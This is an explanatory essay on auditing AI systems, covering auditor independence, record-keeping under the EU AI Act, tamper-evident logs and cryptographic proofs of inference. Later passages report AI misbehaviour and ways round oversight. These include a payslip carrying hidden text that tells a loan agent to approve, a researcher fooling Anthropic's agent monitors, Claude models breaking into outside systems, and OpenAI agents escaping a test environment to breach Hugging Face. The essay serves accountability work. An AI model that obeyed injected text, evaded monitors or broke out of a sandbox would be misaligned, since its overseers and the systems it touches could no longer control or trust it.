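# Auditing AI Systems: What Makes Them Auditable and Whether Audit Results Stay Credible

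## What an AI audit is and what makes a system auditable

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. The auditor reports a conclusion to people who could not make the check themselves. The practice is modelled on financial accounting, where shareholders and lenders rely on outside accountants' reports on a company's books. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, trace part of the demand for AI audits to journalists at ProPublica, a US news organisation, who in 2016 tested COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Some legislatures now require audits of certain systems, and companies also pay for audits voluntarily to reassure customers, investors and insurers. Few of these readers see the evidence,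 and many receive a conclusion that another institution requested, under rules the readers did not set. Whether they can and should rely on it depends first on what kind of check the auditor made.

### The parts of an audit

An audit needs an auditee (the company or public body under examination), criteria, evidence, an auditor, and a conclusion addressed to someone who will rely on it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes the steps in order. The auditee submits documents meant to show that it meets the criteria. The auditor reads them, asks for more documents or interviews staff, and forms a first opinion. Next, the auditor tests whether the evidence is true, for example by having the auditee show how it computed a bias figure. After this testing, the auditor reaches a final opinion and publishes a report that gives the scope of the work, the auditor's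 independence and the level of assurance (how much confidence a reader may take from the report). The testing step is easy to skip but matters most, because without it the auditor has only read the auditee's own documents.

Several related activities lack one or more of these parts. An evaluation measures what a system does. It may use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, or red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for reporting such tests, treats both as forms of evaluation and recommends reporting context that a score alone leaves out: how much time the testers had, what the developer did not let them access, and which later changes would make the result obsolete. A score of 92 per cent on a safety benchmark is evidence, and it becomes part of an audit when someone has set the passing score in advance and someone other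 than the builders reports whether the system reached it.

An impact assessment is an organisation's forecast of whom a planned system might harm, along with what the organisation will do about that harm. Such assessments can carry legal weight. Kenya's High Court halted a national digital identity scheme in 2021 because, as Verma and colleagues recount, the government had not carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law required. An auditor can check whether an assessment exists and whether its predictions held, but the forecast remains the organisation's own. In certification, which usually follows an audit, an outside body formally states that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Buyers typically see the certificate but not the findings behind it.

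In practice, people use the word "audit" much more loosely than this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI components as organisations build them into larger systems, found that over half of the documents specified no auditor role. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and many relied on existing tools such as risk assessments. Readers therefore cannot assume that someone independent carried out an "audit".

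### Who does the auditing

Sources differ on how independent an auditor must be from the people who built the system. *AI auditing* (2024) includes independence in its definition but allows an in-house team to qualify if it is operationally separate from the engineers who made the system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" is a better word than "audit" when a product team checks its own product.

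Outside auditors differ in who chose them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the auditee hires it and "third-party" if the auditee does not, as with a regulator. Other writers use "third-party" for any outsider, including one under contract to the company, so this section uses the terms internal, commissioned and uninvited instead. Twitter's own researchers carried out an internal audit of the site's image-cropping tool and confirmed, as outside researchers also did, that it favoured white faces. A commissioned auditor is an outsider who works at the auditee's request and usually sees more than the public can, on terms the two have negotiated. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru were uninvited auditors when they tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender on a varied set of faces. Their 2018 study, *Gender Shades*, found that IBM's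 system was wrong for about 35 per cent of dark-skinned women and 1 per cent of light-skinned men. They needed nobody's permission, but they could study only what the companies had put on sale.

An auditor can also be independent for only part of an audit. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and notes that different bodies can do each one. If a company picks the test and gathers the data, an outsider who judges the result has only limited independence.

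### Three audits of one hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells a program that scores job applications, and a retailer uses it to decide whom to interview. One auditor might examine the model alone by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. Suppose the scores match in every pair.

Another auditor looks at the whole system in use. The retailer interviews everyone who scores above 80. It interviewed 100 of the 500 men who applied and 60 of the 500 women. The selection rates are 20 and 12 per cent, which gives an impact ratio (one group's rate divided by that of the group selected most often) of 0.6. Women fare much worse even though the test with the names was sound. The model may mark down career breaks, or the gap may appear only at the cut-off the retailer chose.

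A third audit examines the two organisations. The auditor asks who approved the cut-off, whether anyone checked the selection rates again after the vendor updated the model, and what happens when a rejected applicant complains. The answers could be excellent even if the ratio stays at 0.6, and they could be very poor at a firm whose tool happens to treat everyone alike this year.

Diakopoulos names the same three scopes: model, application and governance. Verma and colleagues use two, a narrow audit that probes outputs and a broad one that examines how an organisation governs its systems, and they describe the broad kind as both effective and complete. That seems too generous, since an auditor who reads only governance documents would never compute the 0.6. An auditor who tests only the finished model can also miss problems. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) note in *The necessity of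 AI audit standards boards* that an attacker can tamper with training data without leaving a perceptible trace in the finished model, so someone has to inspect the process that produced it too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction errors" for the general mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part examined in isolation. Anyone told that a hiring tool "passed its audit" should therefore ask which of the three scopes the audit covered.

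### Auditability

Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system, and of the processes for developing, testing, deploying and maintaining it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". They use "transparency" to mean that information about the system's design, data and use is available, and "explainability" to mean that people can understand how it reaches its outputs. Auditability depends on things such as documentation, data with a traceable origin, and access to logs.

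The hiring tool shows that a system can be auditable without being explainable. If the model is a large neural network, even the vendor may be unable to say why one applicant scored 74. But if the vendor has kept every version of the model, and the retailer has logged every score and interview decision along with the applicant's sex, an outsider can recompute the selection rates and rerun last year's applications. That is enough to audit the system against a criterion about selection rates. A simple points scheme could be harder to audit. If recruiters gave five points for a relevant degree and three for each year of experience, then threw away their calculations, the scheme would be easy to explain, but a year later no auditor could establish whom it rejected or whether the recruiters followed it.

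A Dutch case is close to this second situation, except that the records survived. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a simple rule to help it check whether students were entitled to their grants. The rule was based on type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. Anyone could read it and it looked neutral, but people who understood it still knew very little about its effects. Using data and documentation from DUO, outside auditors found that it discriminated indirectly against students with a non-European migration background. The responsible minister apologised in 2024, and the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

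Verma and colleagues also list the opacity of complex models among the main barriers to auditing, which is hard to reconcile with their definition until the audit criterion is specified. If a law obliges the retailer to give rejected applicants the reasons for their scores, no number of logs can replace an explanation. The rival definition in *AuditMAI* (2024) is more useful for this purpose. It defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete audit questions, such as what the developers did to reduce bias.

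Whether a system is auditable depends on the criterion it is audited against. Outsiders could check the error rates of COMPAS but not how it weighed its inputs, because its maker keeps the formula secret. Verma and colleagues cite this secrecy as a failure of auditability, and say that the public argument over the tool's fairness raged because nobody could audit it. But ProPublica did audit its error rates. The journalists compared scores with outcomes and found that the tool labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk at roughly twice the rate of comparable white defendants.

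### Why people accept a conclusion they did not check

People may reject an accurate audit or accept a poor one, depending on whether they see it as legitimate. The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy in 1995 as a general perception or assumption that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a shared system of norms and beliefs. *Organizational Legitimacy*, a 2016 review by Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, including Suchman, repeats the definition but favours dropping "desirable" because it invites confusion with reputation and status. A court, for example, can treat an auditor's finding as a proper basis for a ruling without admiring the auditor.

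Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's own interest. A retailer, for example, accepts a vendor's audit because it needs something to show its lawyers before it can buy. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the thing is right. A trade union might accept the same audit because the auditor had no stake in the sale and tested how the system affects the groups most likely to lose out. Cognitive legitimacy arises when people take something for granted, as when a purchasing clerk files the audit report with the vendor's audited accounts without thinking to read either. Financial audits have long had cognitive legitimacy. AI audits mostly have not earned it, and it would be worrying if people took them for granted when their criteria vary so much.

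People also accept an organisation because others already have. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that an audience has actively judged "proper" from those it merely treats as "accepted", and observe that audiences often accept an organisation because an influential body, such as a state agency, judged it earlier. Shoppers, for example, rely on an inspector to check a food company, which is efficient as long as the inspector does so. But Deephouse and colleagues concede that a regulator may give a prominent organisation only a token look, in which case the official approval is itself a matter of habit. In the same way, a court could accept an AI audit because a regulator did, and a customer could accept it because the court did, without anyone having tested the evidence.

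### Power's objection

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) that political demands for accountability push organisations to formalise their work so that others can audit it. He argued that audits then impose values of their own, often with "unintended and dysfunctional consequences" for the organisation. The retailer's audit could have such consequences even if the retailer broke no rules. If the criterion is the impact ratio at the interview stage, the retailer could meet it by interviewing more women and then rejecting them at a later stage that no auditor measures. Its records would then pass the audit even though its hiring was no fairer.

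AI developers face the same temptation. Manheim and colleagues warn that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", or checking done for appearances. They cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for which the AI company OpenAI had access to the questions and many of the answers. They argue that knowing such material can shape a developer's choices enough to spoil the test, even if the developer never trains on it.

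Power has since qualified the thesis. Power (2000), in *The audit society – second thoughts*, accepted that many of its claims needed more empirical support, including the claim that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argued that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them. The thesis now stands as a warning about a tendency, whose strength in AI has yet to be measured.

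The usual reply is that unchecked claims are worse. Brundage and colleagues argue that without outside auditors the public depends on companies "grading their own homework", which has a poor record in other industries. They think publishing more information would not solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They admit that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and want auditors to set their own metrics and protect the criteria against gaming. Some cases support their argument. A Dutch algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud falsely accused over 20,000 families, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. In Buenos Aires, police used a facial recognition system meant for finding fugitives to look up nearly 15,000 people who were not fugitives, and the system lacked the logs and accuracy records that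 might have exposed the practice sooner.

The reply depends on readers staying equally cautious whether or not an auditor has been involved, and they probably do not. Most buyers partly distrust what a vendor says about its own product, and many will stop doing so once an auditor's name is on the report. If that auditor has only read the vendor's documents, the buyer has lost some healthy suspicion and learned almost nothing. The reply to Power therefore works for audits in which the auditor tests something the auditee could not arrange beforehand. In other audits, a checked claim is not obviously better than an unchecked one.

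## Records that let an auditor reconstruct what a system did

To test more than what the auditee chose to present, an auditor needs the system's logs (automatic records of events) and documents its developers wrote while building it. Verma and colleagues report that many developers regard such documentation as slow and optional because the industry moves fast and they work on several projects at once. People notice the gaps later, when someone disputes a decision.

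### Working back from a rejected loan

Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan in March, is turned down, and complains in November. The auditor starts from the rejection letter and works backwards.

To reconstruct a bank's loan decision, an auditor needs records of the exact model version, its configuration, its output and what the loan officer did with that output. If the bank installed a new version in June, a test in November examines a different system from the one behind earlier decisions. The configuration is the set of choices outside the model itself, such as a cut-off of 60 for approval. Without it, an output such as a score of 64 out of 100 means little. For a language model, the configuration also includes its standing instructions and the setting that controls how random its answers are. The loan officer may have followed the system's recommendation or overruled it, so the auditor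 also needs to know who acted, what they did and what reason they gave.

The records should also include the inputs, both what the applicant typed into a form and what the system retrieved, such as a credit bureau's file on her. The bank has to keep that file as it stood in March, since the bureau may have corrected it afterwards. Every step needs a timestamp so that the auditor can put the events in order and match them against the bureau's own records.

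With all of this, the auditor can run the application again. If the score comes out at 64, the records match the model, and the auditor can then change one detail, such as the applicant's postcode, to see whether the score changes. If the bank did not keep the credit file and the new score is 57, the auditor cannot tell whether the file has changed or the bank has handed over the wrong model.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), lists most of these items in a non-binding guide to record-keeping: the model's version and configuration, the input and its source, the output, the user, and the time of each action. In its example of a system that helps an employer decide promotions, the log also includes the final decision and its justification. The guide presents these records as options and leaves each organisation to work out which ones it needs.

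### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies its main record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to score individuals for credit. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. In the loan example, the provider could be a software vendor and the deployer would be the bank.

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, including the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the origin of the training data, the main design choices, and the changes the provider made over the system's life. The person responsible must sign and date the test reports. Article 18 requires the provider to keep all this available to national authorities until ten years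 after the system went on the market. An auditor could learn from these records what the March model was and how the vendor had tested it, but nothing about the woman's application.

An auditor needs logs to reconstruct what a system did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for lending, so a lender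 could log only faults and unusual inputs, arguably satisfy Article 12, and still be unable to reconstruct an ordinary loan rejection.

Logs may also be deleted before an auditor needs them. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page adds that a financial institution that deploys a system keeps its logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. A bank's retention period therefore depends on that law. A retailer that scores job applicants has only the general rule, and if a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the retailer may already have deleted the log. A regulator could reply that six months was never an appropriate period for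 hiring, where complaints often come late, but the auditor would still not have the log.

Both articles also cover only logs that the company controls. If the bank runs the scoring system on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the logs that the bank's auditor needs. Article 21 lets a competent authority obtain logs from the provider on a reasoned request, but gives no such right to a private auditor or to the applicant.

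The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left these duties mostly unchanged. It does not alter Articles 12, 18, 19 or 26, which will apply to lenders from December 2027. It lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, complete a simplified form of the technical documentation. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that carry out some of the Act's checks, must accept this form. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new versions of the article on technical documentation together. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where it can limit the Act's duties, including those on logging, for AI in products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

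### The draft standard on logging

Article 12 leaves the detail to technical standards, mainly ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. VDE, a German engineering association, summarizes the draft standard clause by clause in *EU AI Act* (2025). According to that summary, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention can each trigger a log entry. Most of the contents VDE lists concern faults: error codes, their severity, the operation that failed, and any attempts to recover. Entries also include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

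That would suit an engineer looking for a fault better than an auditor looking into a rejection. The draft's table of contents, in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is more promising because it lists a user's request and its result as triggers. It also lists unwanted bias and model drift, a gradual change in how well a model fits the cases it receives. But the draft prescribes no fixed format, so two lenders could both follow it and keep logs that an auditor cannot compare without much translation.

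The standard is nearly complete. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for formal comment. The companion is meant to connect the technical requirements to the Act, so that a provider who follows it can be legally presumed to comply. DIN's project page now lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still shows the European version as a final draft.

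### Making later changes visible

Suppose the applicant scored 64, above the cut-off of 60, and the officer rejected her anyway. By November, someone at the bank wants the rejection to look like the model's decision, so they change the 64 in the log to 58. An ordinary log would show no sign of the change, but a tamper-evident log would, because each entry carries a short code that depends on everything before it.

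The code comes from a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value, the hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and a small change in the data gives a different one. The log computes

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || record_i)

where record_i is the new entry, h_{i-1} is the hash of the entry before it, and || means that the system joins the two together. A toy version is easy to check by hand. Let H multiply the previous hash by 7, add the record, and keep the last two digits, starting from 5.

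| Entry | Record | Hash made in March | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income: 38 (thousand euros) | 73 | 73 |
| 2 | Score: 64, later changed to 58 | 75 | 69 |
| 3 | Officer rejects: 1 | 26 | 84 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a final hash of 84 instead of the 26 in the March log, and the hashes first differ at entry 2. The toy function is easy to fool, because changing the third record from 1 to 43 brings the final hash back to 26. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute record with a proper function such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes.

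The chain alone does not stop the bank from recomputing every hash after the altered entry and presenting a consistent new log. To expose the change, someone outside the bank has to hold the old hash. The bank might send its latest hash to a regulator every night or publish it in a ledger that the bank cannot rewrite. Engineers call this step anchoring. A hash that left the bank in March also proves that the entries it covers existed by then. This is relevant to Germer's (2026) complaint in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records.

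A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the bank ran some applications through a copy of the system with logging switched off, the chain would be intact but would not include those applications. A chain also cannot correct a false entry. If the system wrote 58 in the first place, the hashes would protect that false value. The auditor therefore has to compare the log with records that the bank does not control. If the credit bureau answered 1,000 of the bank's queries in March and the log holds 940 applications, the bank has to explain the difference. The draft ISO/IEC standard has a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which should help with accidental outages but probably not with deliberate gaps.

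### Tying the audit report to the model in use

An audit report is of little use to the applicant if the auditor tested one model and the bank runs another. The simplest safeguard is for the auditor to hash the model file and print the hash in the report. A bank that has its own copy of the model can then hash its file and check that the two hashes match. Applicants can't do this, and neither can a bank that sends applications to the vendor's servers and gets back only scores. In that case, the vendor could show the auditor a carefully built model and run a cheaper one for customers.

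A zero-knowledge proof can close this gap by convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The vendor first publishes a commitment, c_W, to the model's weights, W, the numbers that training produced. As with the published hash, the vendor cannot swap the weights later without detection, and nobody can read them from the commitment. When an application x arrives, the model computes the output y = f(W, x), and the vendor constructs a proof that it knows weights W that match c_W and produce y from x. Anyone who holds the commitment can check the proof. If the same c_W appears in the auditor's report, the verifier knows that the output came from the audited model.

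*NanoZK* (2026) describes one way to do this for language models, which process text through a stack of layers. The prover runs the model once, hashes each layer's output, and then proves each layer separately. The hashes ensure that each proof starts from the previous layer's output. Several machines can therefore prove different layers at once, and each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes at the model sizes measured.

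Time has been the main obstacle. *DiFR* (2025) collects figures for two published systems, a general-purpose compiler by Chen and colleagues and zkLLM, which Sun and colleagues built for language models in 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM on a smaller model. The newest measurements are from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and a pass is one run of text through the model.

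| System | Model size (parameters) | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion | about 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 986 seconds to commit, 803 to prove one pass |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388.3 seconds to prove, 2.36 to verify, 183 kB proof |
| zkLLMPoT | 1 to 2 billion | 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens |

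These are separate experiments, so the comparison between rows is rough. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need about 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer, and concludes that such proofs are impractical in production. The estimate looks too pessimistic, because a vendor needs to commit to its weights only once per version, and one pass over a finished text can in principle cover all of its tokens. In the *zkLLMPoT* results, a model with 104 times as many parameters also took only 8.3 times as long. Two minutes is still far too slow for every chatbot reply, but it is practical for a disputed loan, or for a random sample of decisions that an auditor picks after the vendor has committed.

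Much faster methods exist, but they have drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals the values along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, and verification takes about 12 milliseconds. However, the proof is about 3.4 MB and includes the weights on that path, so every check discloses a little of the model. The client also sees only part of the computation. A vendor that guards its weights closely may prefer the slower method, which takes two minutes.

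Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation itself. It could show that the audited model gave the applicant a score of 64, but not whether the bank applied a cut-off of 60, whether the credit file was genuine, or whether an officer overruled the result. Proving that the bank used the audited model also does not make that model any fairer.

### Random outputs and frequent updates

A conventional credit model gives the same score whenever it receives the same data. A language model usually draws each token at random from a set of likely ones, so a second run may produce a different answer. The bank can log the seed, the number that starts the random draw, and the auditor can reuse it. The answer may still differ, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks. *DiFR* addresses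 how to check a provider's outputs despite this variation. The auditor has to allow enough mismatch for honest providers to pass, but not so much that a provider can pass while running a slightly degraded model.

Because the model's output can vary between runs, the auditor should also ask how often it would reject the same application. Suppose the auditor runs the March application 100 times and the model recommends rejection in 30 of them. The log shows which answer the applicant got, and the reruns show that it depended partly on chance. The auditor can learn both facts only if the bank kept the model as well as the log.

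Frequent updates create a different problem, because changing even a single weight changes the model's hash, whether or not any applicant would notice. A vendor that updates its model weekly would have an out-of-date audit report within days. A new cut-off or new set of instructions can also change who gets a loan without changing the model's hash, so the commitment should cover the configuration as well as the weights.

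Somebody then has to decide which changes call for a new audit. For its own assessments, the AI Act requires a new one after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Providers can describe planned changes in their technical documentation. This makes sense for a vendor that retrains the same model on new data each month, provided that the auditor tested the retraining procedure and not just the first model it produced. But it also gives vendors a reason to describe their plans broadly.

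### Personal data in the logs

A record that lets an auditor rerun a loan application contains the applicant's income, debts and address, so storing many of these records creates a risk. AESIA's guide therefore includes confidentiality and secure deletion among its principles, along with integrity and availability.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, offers a compromise, which is to log hashes of the inputs and outputs instead of the raw content. The paper suggests that this would preserve auditability, but that is only partly true. If the applicant still has her form, the auditor can hash it and confirm that it is the one the bank processed. But no auditor can compute selection rates or rerun applications from hashes alone. Hashing a single field, such as income, also gives weak protection unless the bank mixes in a secret value first, because someone can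 hash every plausible figure until one matches.

Hashes are more useful for making deletion compatible with a tamper-evident log. If the chain contains only each record's hash and the record itself is stored elsewhere, the bank can erase the record when its retention period ends without breaking the chain. The auditor can still see that an entry existed and when.

Data on ethnicity or health is harder to keep for an audit. Auditors may need it to measure discrimination, and the amended AI Act allows providers to process it to detect bias when they cannot do so any other way. The same article requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A provider that corrects a bias must therefore delete the data an outsider would need to repeat the measurement. It should at least keep the method, the totals for each group and the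 signed test report, though an auditor who has only these must trust that the provider calculated the totals correctly.

### Agents that call tools and other agents

Suppose the bank now replaces its scoring program with an agent, a system that uses a language model to plan its steps and other software to carry them out. The agent fetches the credit file, asks another company's agent to confirm the applicant's salary, and drafts the decision. If the decision is wrong, the error could have started at any of these steps.

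*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a log should record for each tool call: the instruction behind it, the agent's permissions, the data the agent sent and received, the outcome of any policy check, and the delegation chain, which shows who had passed authority to whom. The log should capture the chain at the moment of the call because someone may later withdraw or narrow a permission, and the final state would not show whether the agent had been entitled to look up, for example, an applicant's salary. Links between entries let an auditor follow the salary figure into the decision about the applicant, but they take the most resources to record and search.

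The sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* links the session, the agent's plan, the tool call and the permission the call used. An investigator could then find every call that used a particular permission after the plan had changed. This would help if, for example, a loan applicant had uploaded a payslip with hidden text telling the agent to approve the loan.

Agents also make tamper-evidence more important, because an agent may have access to its own log. An attacker who takes over an agent could use it to erase traces of the attack. *Authorization Architectures* reports that the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with. In practice, a separate component should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies hash-based records to agents that work through long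 tasks, and anchors the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. It cites a 1997 report by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee on "forward integrity", which means that an intruder who breaks in today cannot alter yesterday's entries without detection.

The salary check remains the weak point, because half of it happened at another company. Each company has its own log, with its own identifiers and clocks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a design, BlockA2A, in which several organisations anchor their records to a common ledger so that none has sole custody. According to the paper, this helps against tampering but does not match one organisation's entries to another's. A shared reference number for each task would help, if every company in the chain agreed to pass it on.

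Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. That agreement could cover logs and reference numbers. The duty does not apply to suppliers whose tools are published under a free and open-source licence, unless those tools are general-purpose models. If the salary-checking company kept no log, the bank's auditor could tell when the company's agent reported an income of €38,000, but not where the agent got the figure.

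## What auditors may see and how much they can conclude

An auditor can use a bank's logs or a vendor's model files only if the companies hand them over, and a private auditor usually has to negotiate for each item. Companies resist because the material may contain trade secrets, personal data or details that would help an attacker. The auditor can draw only the conclusions that the shared material supports.

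Much of the current debate goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They observed that outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). They also described "outside-the-box" access to the code, documents, data and internal test results behind a model. They concluded that auditors with only black-box access can scrutinise far less, and that every auditor should state what access they had.

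### Sending inputs and reading outputs

An auditor with black-box access can support claims about how a system responded to the test inputs. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only this access to show that commercial systems misjudged the gender of dark-skinned women. A single bad output proves that a system can produce it, and testing many varied inputs gives an estimate of how often it does. An auditor cannot show this way that a system never does something, because some inputs always remain untested.

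Auditors can also learn little about causes from outputs alone. Suppose the hiring tool scores CVs with a career break six points lower. The model may penalise the gap in dates, or something that tends to go with it, such as older qualifications. An auditor can often narrow down the cause by varying one detail at a time, but is still inferring a mechanism they have not seen. Similarly, when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. An auditor who cannot switch the filter off cannot tell how the model would behave without it.

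An auditor with black-box access also has to trust that the answers come from the model customers use, unless the vendor can show this with something like a zero-knowledge proof. Such access is still much better than nothing, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum an audit needs.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the weights can search for failures by calculating how each small change to an input would change the output, then adjusting the input step by step towards a bad result. If this search finds no failures, that is much stronger evidence that the system resists attack than a list of attacks that happened to fail.

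The auditor can also fine-tune (briefly train) a copy of the model. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin, some fine-tuning will show whether the model still has the knowledge. If it does, the developer can truthfully claim that the model on sale refuses such requests, but not that it lacks the knowledge. This difference matters if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

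Activations may help auditors learn what a model is computing when its answer looks innocent. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not. The result is suggestive, but it does not show how much the weights alone helped, because the successful team also had the training data. The paper also cites work in which lie detectors that used a model's internals slightly outperformed those that used only its text.

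### Documents, staff and training data

Auditors need documents and interviews to establish whether a company followed its own safety policy, what its staff knew before a release, and who decided to go ahead, because a model's outputs and weights can't show these things. They can use training data to check other claims, such as whether benchmark questions leaked into training or whether a hiring model learned from biased decisions.

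METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has used this kind of access in a series of reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. To review a report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The documents included an unredacted draft of a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team. For its review of a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

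Access to a company's working systems can show auditors things they could not learn from documents such as a monitoring policy. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors this way.

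Document access is limited because the company usually chooses the documents and may be wrong about what it has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. The company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of the model breaking into real outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth break-in in a set that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's involvement led the company to discover the gap, but an auditor who accepted the original set would have missed the fourth case too.

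An auditor can have a more privileged kind of access and still lack a more basic one. After autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, though any paying customer can query a model that is on sale.

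### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues think the argument over access has neglected two other resources an auditor may lack, which are data (the number of queries they can send) and the computing power to analyse the answers. They measure how access, data and computing power work together by replacing the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They varied the amount of each resource, tested the probe with every combination, and scored its work against the known right answer. Combinations with equal scores form a curve. If a curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can trade one for the other.

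They began with fairness. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no prediction, and had the probe estimate each one's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

More queries, up to 100 per estimate, cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's raw scores and hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output) cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is defined by outputs, which a black-box auditor already has. An auditor who wants to measure the retailer's selection rates should therefore ask for more applications before the weights.

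The results were very different in a test with 1,500 classifiers where the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to another input, chosen to flip the prediction while looking plausible. The researchers measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe with access only to predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Adding the raw score improved detection by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. Even with access to all of these, the average was only about 0.69, well short of reliable detection. Using more than about 100 queries per model barely helped.

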